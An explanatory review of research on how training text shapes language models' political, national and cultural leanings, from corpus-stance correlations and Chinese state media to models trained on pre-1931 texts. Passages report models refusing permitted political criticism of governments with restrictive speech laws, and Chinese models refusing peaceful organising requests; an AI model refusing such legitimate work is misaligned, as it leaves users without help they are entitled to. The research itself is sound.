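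Left-leaning and right-leaning text also come from different mixes of sources. In Olmo 2's pretraining corpus, blogs accounted for 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones, while well-known news outlets accounted for 7% and 11%. The Guardian and HuffPost were major sources on the left, and some right-leaning text came from online communities such as FreeRepublic. In the midtraining corpus, right-leaning text was almost entirely blog posts, and two fundamentalist Christian sites, Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, were among the prominent sources. Because professional journalism makes up a larger share of the left-leaning text, a model trained on this material could learn that conservatives are more likely to write like bloggers, as well as that there are fewer of them.

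### Does each model match its own corpus?

To compare text with behaviour, Ceron and colleagues needed to score both on the same issues. For the models, they used 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six forms, including a negated and a reversed one, combined these with 12 instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement, which deals with much of the trouble over wording. The model's stance on a statement is

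S = (A − D) / (A + D)

where A is the number of answers that agree and D the number that disagree. A score of 1 means that the model always agrees, and a score near 0 means that it keeps changing sides.

The researchers then combined the statements into eight policy issues, giving consistent answers more weight:

stance on an issue = Σ |S| × (a × S) / Σ |S|

Here a is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. Suppose an issue has two statements, both in favour of the policy, and a model scores 0.9 on one and −0.1 on the other. The plain average is 0.4, but the weighted stance is 0.8. The weighting stops erratic answers from hiding a clear position, but also makes models look more decided than they are.

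Language models labelled whether each political document in a corpus supported or opposed each policy. A corpus's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number opposing, divided by their sum. Qwen3.6, one of the two models, had an average precision of 0.77 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.88 (the share of true cases it found) on 200 documents labelled by hand. Its precision was lowest on law and order, at 0.69. The stances below come from the counts that Ceron and colleagues publish.

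| Policy | The Pile | RefinedWeb | Olmo 2 pretraining | Olmo 2 preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Free-market economics | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
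| Budget restraint | −0.47 | −0.41 | −0.56 | −0.78 |
| Restrictive migration | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.36 |

Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was not statistically significant.

The base models mostly leaned in the same directions as the finished assistants, but only weakly, because their answers were inconsistent. In Olmo 2, the base model's leanings had a correlation of 0.88 with those of its pretraining corpus. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's leanings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the fine-tuning data, and the figure was still 0.93 after preference training. Olmo 3 was very similar. This pattern suggests that the lean was there before post-training. But the post-training data leaned the same way, often more strongly.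 Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had a significantly stronger lean than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues, and its preference set did on three. The assistants' firmer answers could come from that data or from learning to answer questions, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two.

A correlation of 0.88 across only eight issues is limited evidence that a model follows its own corpus. For a single model, the 95% confidence interval around such a correlation runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.98, even if the issues are independent, which political issues seldom are.

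The bigger difficulty is that the corpora resemble one another. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of the Pile and RefinedWeb at 0.997. If a model correlates at r with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at q with another, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must lie within

rq ± √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

A model that matches RefinedWeb at 0.88 must therefore match the Pile at between 0.84 and 0.91, even if it never trained on the Pile. Its match with RefinedWeb is not enough to tell which of the two datasets it learned from.

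A model could do this well without learning from either. By the researchers' own coding, every corpus in the table takes the left-leaning side of all eight issues. A model that gave the left-leaning answer with equal strength on every issue would correlate with the Pile at 0.90. We would expect the 0.88 correlation if models absorb the politics of their particular corpus, but also if they absorb what all English web text has in common, or if something else makes them lean left.

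Correlation also ignores how strongly each corpus leans, and the corpora do differ in strength. Ceron and colleagues compared the Pile and RefinedWeb with each of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining corpora on all eight issues, and 15 of the 32 comparisons showed significant differences. All four comparisons were significant on foreign policy and on free-market economics, three on environmental protection, two on the welfare state, one each on liberal society and migration, and none on law and order or budget restraint. A sharper test would be to check whether the models differ on the same issues as their corpora. If Pythia and Falcon differed from Olmo mainly on foreign policy and free-market economics, and hardly at all on law and order, that would be evidence that each model's leanings follow its own training data.

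### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used more and narrower questions, drawn from 32 US Supreme Court cases on which researchers had surveyed the public. One case concerned whether states could ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The court sided with the churches, as did 77.4% of Republicans in the survey and 29% of Democrats. The team had eight models answer each question 30 times. They also searched five corpora for documents on each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

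Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated at 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, the corpus they had trained on. But six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not published. Another model, BLOOMZ, had no significant correlation with either of the corpora nearest to its own training data. It is multilingual, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its text in other languages carried different politics. (Text in those languages can also include more state media.)

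Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. These correlations need a formal comparison because both depend on the same answers to the same 32 questions, so they tend to rise and fall together. The Williams test, which is designed for such cases, found no significant difference between them. GPT-4o and the two Olmo models matched three of the corpora significantly better than any human group. That supports a link between models and web text in general, but not between each model and its own corpus.

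Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. If its political leanings biased its ratings, the corpora would appear politically closer to the models than they are. The same risk applies whenever language models label the text, as they did in the study by Ceron and colleagues.

### The same articles from two encyclopedias

Changing the text while holding everything else fixed avoids these problems. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment close to this. The team took 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Other researchers have found that Grokipedia's political content and sources lean to the right of Wikipedia's. The team fine-tuned one copy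 of a Qwen3 model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, so the training texts covered the same subjects but treated them differently.

They then tested the copies in debates instead of with a questionnaire. A simulated user argued for or against one of the 62 Political Compass statements over five turns, and a panel of language models judged whether the tested model accepted the argument. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because of state overreach. Before any fine-tuning, the four models in the main study were on average 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument than the right-wing user's argument for the same position.

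In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this gap was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia, a difference of 14.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.9). In the 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding gaps were 8.6 and 0.1 points. Training on Grokipedia removed the preference for left-wing arguments but did not create a comparable preference for right-wing ones.

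This is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation across eight issues, and it covers how a model treats the people it talks to as well as how it answers questionnaires. The result is still not the corpus effect defined earlier, because the models had already learned from trillions of tokens before they were trained on a concentrated set of political articles, and no further post-training followed that could have weakened the effect. The larger model shifted less, which may mean that such training affects larger models less, though two models are too few to tell. No one appears to have published the full experiment, which would pretrain two models from scratch on politically different text and then give them the same post-training.

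The two encyclopedias also probably differ much more than the Pile and RefinedWeb, whose political stances are nearly the same. Developers who rely on similar web text can expect similar political leanings from it. Adding a partisan archive would change the mix, but the archive would be a small part of a very large corpus, unlike the articles in this experiment.

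## How do language and national media shape a model's defaults?

The political corpora discussed so far were mostly in English, but commercial assistants also train on text in many other languages, some of it from countries where the government decides what newspapers may print. When a model answers in Chinese, it draws more heavily on Chinese text. The same model could therefore give different political answers in different languages, and models from different companies could share these differences if they were trained on the same web pages.

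In July 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues published six linked studies of this idea in a *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*. Five are about China, where the researchers could trace news articles to government-written scripts. The sixth compares 37 other countries.

### State-scripted text in web corpora

The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both kinds state-coordinated media. They then searched for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state-coordinated article. Two texts of equal length with no repeated sequences meet this threshold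 if they share at least a fifth of their sequences.

About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues also report that matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copied text with the pages of a single website. The fairer ratio is 12 to 1, which they found by searching for copied Wikipedia text in the same way.

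Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the scripted text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages by website and found that state media outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in the open FineWeb corpora. This lower figure is compatible with the 1.64% figure, since 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%.

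State media make up a larger share of pages in languages with less text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). Li and colleagues count independent public broadcasters as state media, so not all of these pages are propaganda. Such broadcasters supply all the state media pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. In English, state media fell from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Some came from a 2025 decision to reclassify the agency that runs Voice of America as government-controlled, though the share still rose from 33% to 82% under the 2022 classification.

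*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda and filtered Russian text on certain topics. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so web pages on those subjects mostly express the view the state allows. Filtering can reduce the share of training data that expresses that view, but the opinions people were unable to publish are still missing.

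OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised scripted text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models completed them almost exactly. The models did so for 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The researchers estimated that the state-media phrases were less predictable than the others, so guessing is unlikely to explain the result. Both companies probably trained on this text, but the test doesn't show how much of it they used, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

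### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, and a third on other Chinese documents from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated ones removed. They matched the unscripted news articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a snapshot after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned all the snapshots on the same English instructions.

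The snapshots answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, fine-tuned in the same way, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the snapshot's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less often.

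After training on 64,000 documents, the copies differed in their answers to "Is China an autocracy?" The copy trained on general web text answered yes, as did the original model. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

This experiment comes close to measuring the corpus effect, but the relevant figure is the gap between the copies, because part of the 80% comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The 80% also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

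The effect is probably smaller in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to balance the new articles, and the model trained on them last, when they have the most influence. CulturaX contains about 60 other Chinese documents for each matching one. Companies also do far more post-training than this experiment did. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but the added articles still came last.

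The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but they affected answers in other languages too, including English. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models show the same pattern, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

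### The same question in two languages

The fourth study tested that prediction. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects.

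The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

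Their fifth study used real user questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, taken from WildChat and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the gap remained. In a sample of Chinese political requests from WildChat, half were for ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or work document, so a slanted answer may reach people besides the user who requested it.

Most of these models were out of date by the time the paper appeared. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the politics site Good Authority, reports that the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated their analyses with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added models from DeepSeek and xAI. The newer models completed the official phrases more often than the older ones.

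Models that interpret images show a similar gap between languages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, gave nine open models politically sensitive photographs and questions about the same subjects, in Chinese and in English. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer promoted the Chinese government's official account, for instance by calling a detention centre a vocational school. The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

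log-odds of official framing = α + γ × (Chinese prompt) + δ × (Chinese developer) + τ

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false, α is the starting level, and τ depends on the task. The estimate of γ means that asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of official framing by 3.67. In the two non-Chinese models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, official framing rose from 1.6% of answers in English to 6.4% in Chinese. In the seven Chinese models, it rose from 7.1% to 18.7%. The increase was larger in percentage points for the Chinese models, but their odds roughly tripled, while the odds for the non-Chinese models roughly quadrupled. Human experts noticed more official framing than the judge did, so the true percentages are probably higher.

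Models from at least four Western companies therefore shift in the same direction when the user switches to Chinese. Training on shared web text would explain this, because it would make rival models resemble one another while each gave Chinese and English speakers different answers.

Besides state-scripted news, there are two other possible causes: text that people wrote freely in Chinese may also be kinder to China than English text is, and companies may do less post-training in Chinese. Comparing scripts helps test the first possibility, because people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly write in traditional characters and mainland censorship has shaped less of their text. Ahmed and colleagues made this comparison in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) and found evidence of censorship bias in every model they tested, including Western ones. The comparison may understate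 the bias, since the Llama experiment showed that text in simplified characters also affects answers in traditional ones.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Finland. National media in these countries probably supply much of the text about national politics in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English, then compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

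The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the country's language was the one more favourable to those in power. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the local language. A repeat of the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries showed the same pattern.

A correlation between countries cannot show that state media caused the gap. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online in their languages, and companies may pay less attention to those languages in post-training. Two checks make some other explanations less likely. The pattern held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It didn't appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same languages, so the models weren't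 just more flattering in some languages than in others. A smaller test on national vaccination schedules suggested that public health agencies can influence answers in the same way, particularly in languages that few other countries use. These results could arise without any government targeting AI models, and the researchers have no evidence that any did.

A model can also avoid criticising a government because of what it has learned about the law. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that Meta's Oversight Board ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those concerning five freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand or Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal law or laws against insulting the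 monarch. A plausible cause is a general caution about illegal requests, learned in post-training and applied to a user whom those laws don't cover. Favourable news coverage is an unlikely cause. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so models can have learned about such laws without behaving this way.

### Cultural defaults

Language may also affect values that have little to do with governments, such as how much weight to give religion or personal freedom. Researchers often measure these by giving models questions from the World Values Survey and comparing their answers with those of people in different countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised much of the variation between countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression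 values.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five GPT models with national survey data. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, even when the prompt specified another culture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports similar results for models from several companies. Their answers were mostly secular-rational and self-expressive in every language tested, except that some models became more traditional and survival-oriented in Hindi. Preferences also varied widely within each country, so even a model that matched a country's average would not match the preferences of many people there.

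In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), by contrast, the language of the prompt had a significant effect, moving answers towards the opinions of particular countries. Both results can be true, because a question in Arabic may move a model's answers some way towards Egyptian opinion and still leave them closer to Swedish opinion.

The usual explanation for these defaults is that the training text is mostly English, which would also explain why different companies' models are similar. Post-training would explain the similarity too, if the companies have similar ideas of a good answer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with the assistants made from them and found that post-training changed cultural norms differently in different model families. Surveys of finished assistants therefore can't show how much of the pattern comes from pretraining.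 The Llama experiment varied the pretraining text, but its questions were about China's government, not wider cultural values.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problems with questionnaires described in the previous section by not asking models to state their own opinions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, from Edward Snowden to Soviet leaders, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

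The researchers tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and looked for the main patterns in the scores. The largest pattern, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were closer to the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were closer to the conservative end. Models from different regions differed in much the same way as answers in those regions' languages.

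The contrast was sharpest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it cannot separate their effects. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. But creators choose both the pretraining text and the post-training, so the conclusion would hold whether pretraining or post-training was responsible. Models from the same region also differed, including those from different American companies, which complicates the regional comparison.

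### Text or post-training in Chinese models?

Chinese developers have a legal reason to shape political answers deliberately. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules cover both training data and answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu looked for signs of such control by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, most of them many times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

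Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the difference between languages should be much larger. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the explanation that the Chinese models are weaker in general. It is weaker evidence against an effect of training data, because censorship removes text on the same sensitive subjects from the Chinese web. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, predates the 2023 rules, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

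The kinds of request that Chinese models refuse also suggest deliberate control. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied only the country in otherwise identical political requests. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China substantially more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media have the same priorities. Training on favourable news alone would not readily explain a refusal to help with a pro-government rally, but the researchers say they cannot tell which part of development produced the pattern.

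Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it gives more direct evidence. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the assistant's activations on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on prompts about topics sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models did not show this failure. This suggests that post-training introduced the sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba, which makes Qwen, intended it.

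*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also traces geopolitical bias to post-training, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Chinese companies' assistants varied. Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over the United States, Japan and France, but much less over Venezuela and Indonesia. Baichuan 2 favoured China only over Venezuela and Indonesia, while GLM leaned slightly against China. If these companies used similar Chinese web text, as seems likely, that text can't explain why their assistants differ so much.

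Later models are not always more open. On a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese, while the company's later reasoning model, R1, scored 0 in both Chinese and English. Waight and colleagues found R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions in both languages. A slant this strong in English is hard to attribute to Chinese text alone, because American models probably trained on some of the same pages and have a much weaker slant.

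Pretraining text probably still contributes to what Chinese models write when they answer. Yang and colleagues found that over four generations of Alibaba's image models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% while official framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. A model can refuse with a stock apology, but to give a fluent official account of Xinjiang or Taiwan it needs facts, phrases and arguments, and state media supply plenty of them. Post-training may then determine how readily the model uses that material. However, the generations also differed in size and design, and the results don't show which stage of training caused the increase.

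Political habits can also pass from one model to another through later training data. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that models trained on R1's answers picked up some of its censorship. Developers outside China also use Chinese models' answers. For example, the Allen Institute took preferred answers for Olmo 3 from Qwen3. The amount of censorship passed on probably depends on how many of the answers concern China.

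## Do models trained on old texts judge differently?

Chinese and American models differ in many ways, but they still learn from much of the same web. Models trained only on documents from before a certain date come closer to sharing almost no text with modern models, because their developers leave out web pages, modern newspapers and chatbot replies. If the choice of text can change a model's moral judgements, these models ought to judge differently from modern ones.

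### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest of these models, released in April 2026. Its developers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American works of that age are in the public domain.

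They also built a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of computation, but trained it on FineWeb. Apart from old books and quotations since put online, the two corpora should have very little in common. Comparing the two base models therefore fits the definition of the corpus effect, which calls for very different corpora and no post-training. According to the developers' model cards on Hugging Face, published under the account talkie-lm, the twin is available only as a base model, for controlled comparisons, while the 1930 model also has a chat version. Anyone comparing two finished assistants would first have to post-train the twin in the same way.

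No one appears to have published a test of the pair's values, but Levine and colleagues compared the two models' abilities. The models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. Talkie scored lower on knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. Levine and colleagues leave for later research the question of how the source of the training text affects a model's persona and dispositions.

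The closest thing to a values test is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Some questions ask for a short passage by a particular kind of writer, such as a contributor to a religious magazine in 1903. A model passes if it gives the authentic passage a higher probability than several false ones. Talkie did so 24.9% of the time and its twin 13.6%. Style probably explains much of this difference, since modern models tend to give modern phrasing a higher probability whatever opinion it expresses.

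One of the questions also shows that a corpus from before 1931 has no single outlook. It concerns how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A commission of the colonial government gave Macaulay much of the credit in 1882, but the Indian historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves. Testing talkie's values therefore requires establishing which opinions it gives when the prompt doesn't specify a writer.

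### Twelve moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral verdicts from talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They mainly wanted to know whether trying to predict a model's verdicts would make people think less highly of the morals of the past. Among 240 British and American volunteers, those who worked with talkie came to think less highly of past morals, while those who worked with GPT-5.5 hardly changed their minds.

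The researchers started with about 420 question wordings, mostly from old Gallup polls, and added 44 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They had picked those 44 because public opinion on them had moved the most. They kept only questions that asked for a moral judgement and made sense in both periods, which left 41, and selected 12 of these. The topics were married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, and openly gay teachers.

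The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. One described a wife who takes a paid job although her husband earns enough for both of them, and stopped before the verdict. The model filled in a one-word verdict and then gave a reason. They repeated this 25 times for each sentence and chose one reply as the model's official answer, favouring the side that came up most often. Talkie's answers described spanking and the death penalty for murder as justifiable, and interracial marriage as unsuccessful, on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony.

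The two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12 questions. This figure can't be used to estimate how often they would disagree on moral questions in general, because the set, as Yakura and colleagues describe it, consists of contested moral positions and is not a neutral sample of moral topics. Even among the 41 questions that passed the screening, the models could disagree on as few as ten (24%) or as many as 39 (95%), depending on their answers to the 29 that were not used. A list that included theft, cruelty to animals and keeping promises might well have produced much more agreement.

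GPT-5.5 is also a poor stand-in for the modern twin because it is a commercial assistant with its own post-training. It did not pick a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Forced choice also made the Political Compass results hard to interpret. The researchers suggest using the modern twin in future, which would remove the differences in size and design.

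The researchers checked whether talkie's verdicts match what people thought at the time by comparing them with the oldest available polls for the eight Gallup questions. Five matched. Tossing a coin for each question would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion after 1930. Others may arise because the people who published books and articles did not think like the general public.

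In their conversations with talkie, several volunteers pointed out that the model endorsed equality as a principle but judged particular groups by a different standard, which the verdicts alone would not show. A questionnaire about general principles could therefore make talkie and a modern model look similar even though they judge specific cases very differently.

### Prejudice in old newspapers and books

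*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives the most careful account of prejudice in a historical model. Kocur trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in newspapers and magazines. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger models both continued with an antisemitic newspaper column. The smaller of these two described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a common stereotype at the time. The largest model's column read like a population study, with made-up statistics that contradicted each other within three lines.

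The phrase invites that kind of column, so the response shows only that the model can write one. To see how often prejudice appears without an invitation, Kocur used 2,577 neutral prompts taken from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That implies prejudice in about 1.2% of all the continuations, far less often than with the inviting phrase, though with so few examples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

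Kocur also had five modern language models judge an earlier set of continuations by the same written criterion. Across the five models, the highest rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. Most of the studies described so far use a language model to classify opinions, and this result suggests that doing so is much less reliable for old prose.

Historical models can also connect ideas differently. *TimeCapsule* (2026) maps the internal representations of 50 words in a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. On the map, "progress" lies near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it lies near "improvement" and "machine". The researchers chose words associated with civilisation and empire, so many of the possible neighbours were imperial, but this was equally true for the modern model. Maps of this kind distort distances. An association between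 two words also doesn't reveal an opinion, because a model could link progress with empire whether its sources praised the connection or attacked it.

The English model in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) has 7.24 billion parameters, far more than Kocur's, and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues asked it what nine words meant, and it described a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle and a railway as the track itself. They did not measure its attitudes, but they warn that it may write things modern readers find offensive, and they call its outlook one possible worldview of 1913.

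### Modern models with old texts added

An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covers a much longer period, with a small and a large model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, 18 in all. The researchers further pretrained Meta's Llama 3 models on texts from each century, then fine-tuned them all on the same kind of instructions, chosen to be neutral about values and not tied to any period. They wanted to test whether an AI system could follow, or even predict, changes in human morality, so that it would not entrench the values of its own time.

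Each model's values are described by 19 numbers based on 5,104 questions, which draw on moral dilemmas, a worldview questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test that researchers also give to commercial models. Two models count as similar if their 19 numbers, treated as vectors, point in similar directions. Using the same starting model and instructions for every century removes several of the differences between talkie and GPT-5.5. But Llama 3 had already been trained on trillions of tokens of modern text, so the thirteenth-century version is a modern model with some additional training on medieval text. Its distance from the others therefore probably understates the effect of changing the whole corpus.

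*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) applies a similar method to books from single decades. When a prompt concerned a woman's fiancé, a model fine-tuned on books from the 1950s referred to a same-sex relationship 2% of the time, and one fine-tuned on books from the 2010s did so 12% of the time. The share of answers linking Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48% over the same decades. These changes are substantial, but they required text from single decades separated by sixty years of social change. Companies that collect web pages in the same year work with much more similar text.

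### What else separates old models from new ones

Some of the difference between talkie and a modern model may come from transcription errors rather than the opinions in their texts. Everything in talkie's corpus comes from paper, and the software that turns scans into text makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie and its twin therefore don't learn equally from the same amount of computation. In the Polish corpus, nine of 20 sampled passages were beyond repair, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns.

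Partly for this reason, historical models are weak. Luo and colleagues report that talkie's base model scored 55.8% on a set of easy school science questions, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 50.8%. A recent Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%. A weak model may judge harshly because it has missed a qualification in the question.

A model trained on old texts may also interpret the question differently. When Yakura and colleagues tried the words "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie took them to be about childbirth, so the researchers had to add "deliberately". Kocur's largest model, asked when Poland joined the European Union, gave the year 1669 and wrote about a union of dynasties. The style of a question matters too. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the English of around 1800, the Qwen model's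 accuracy fell from 66% to 54%, while their own model's rose from 36% to 40%. A values test in modern English could put a historical model at a similar disadvantage.

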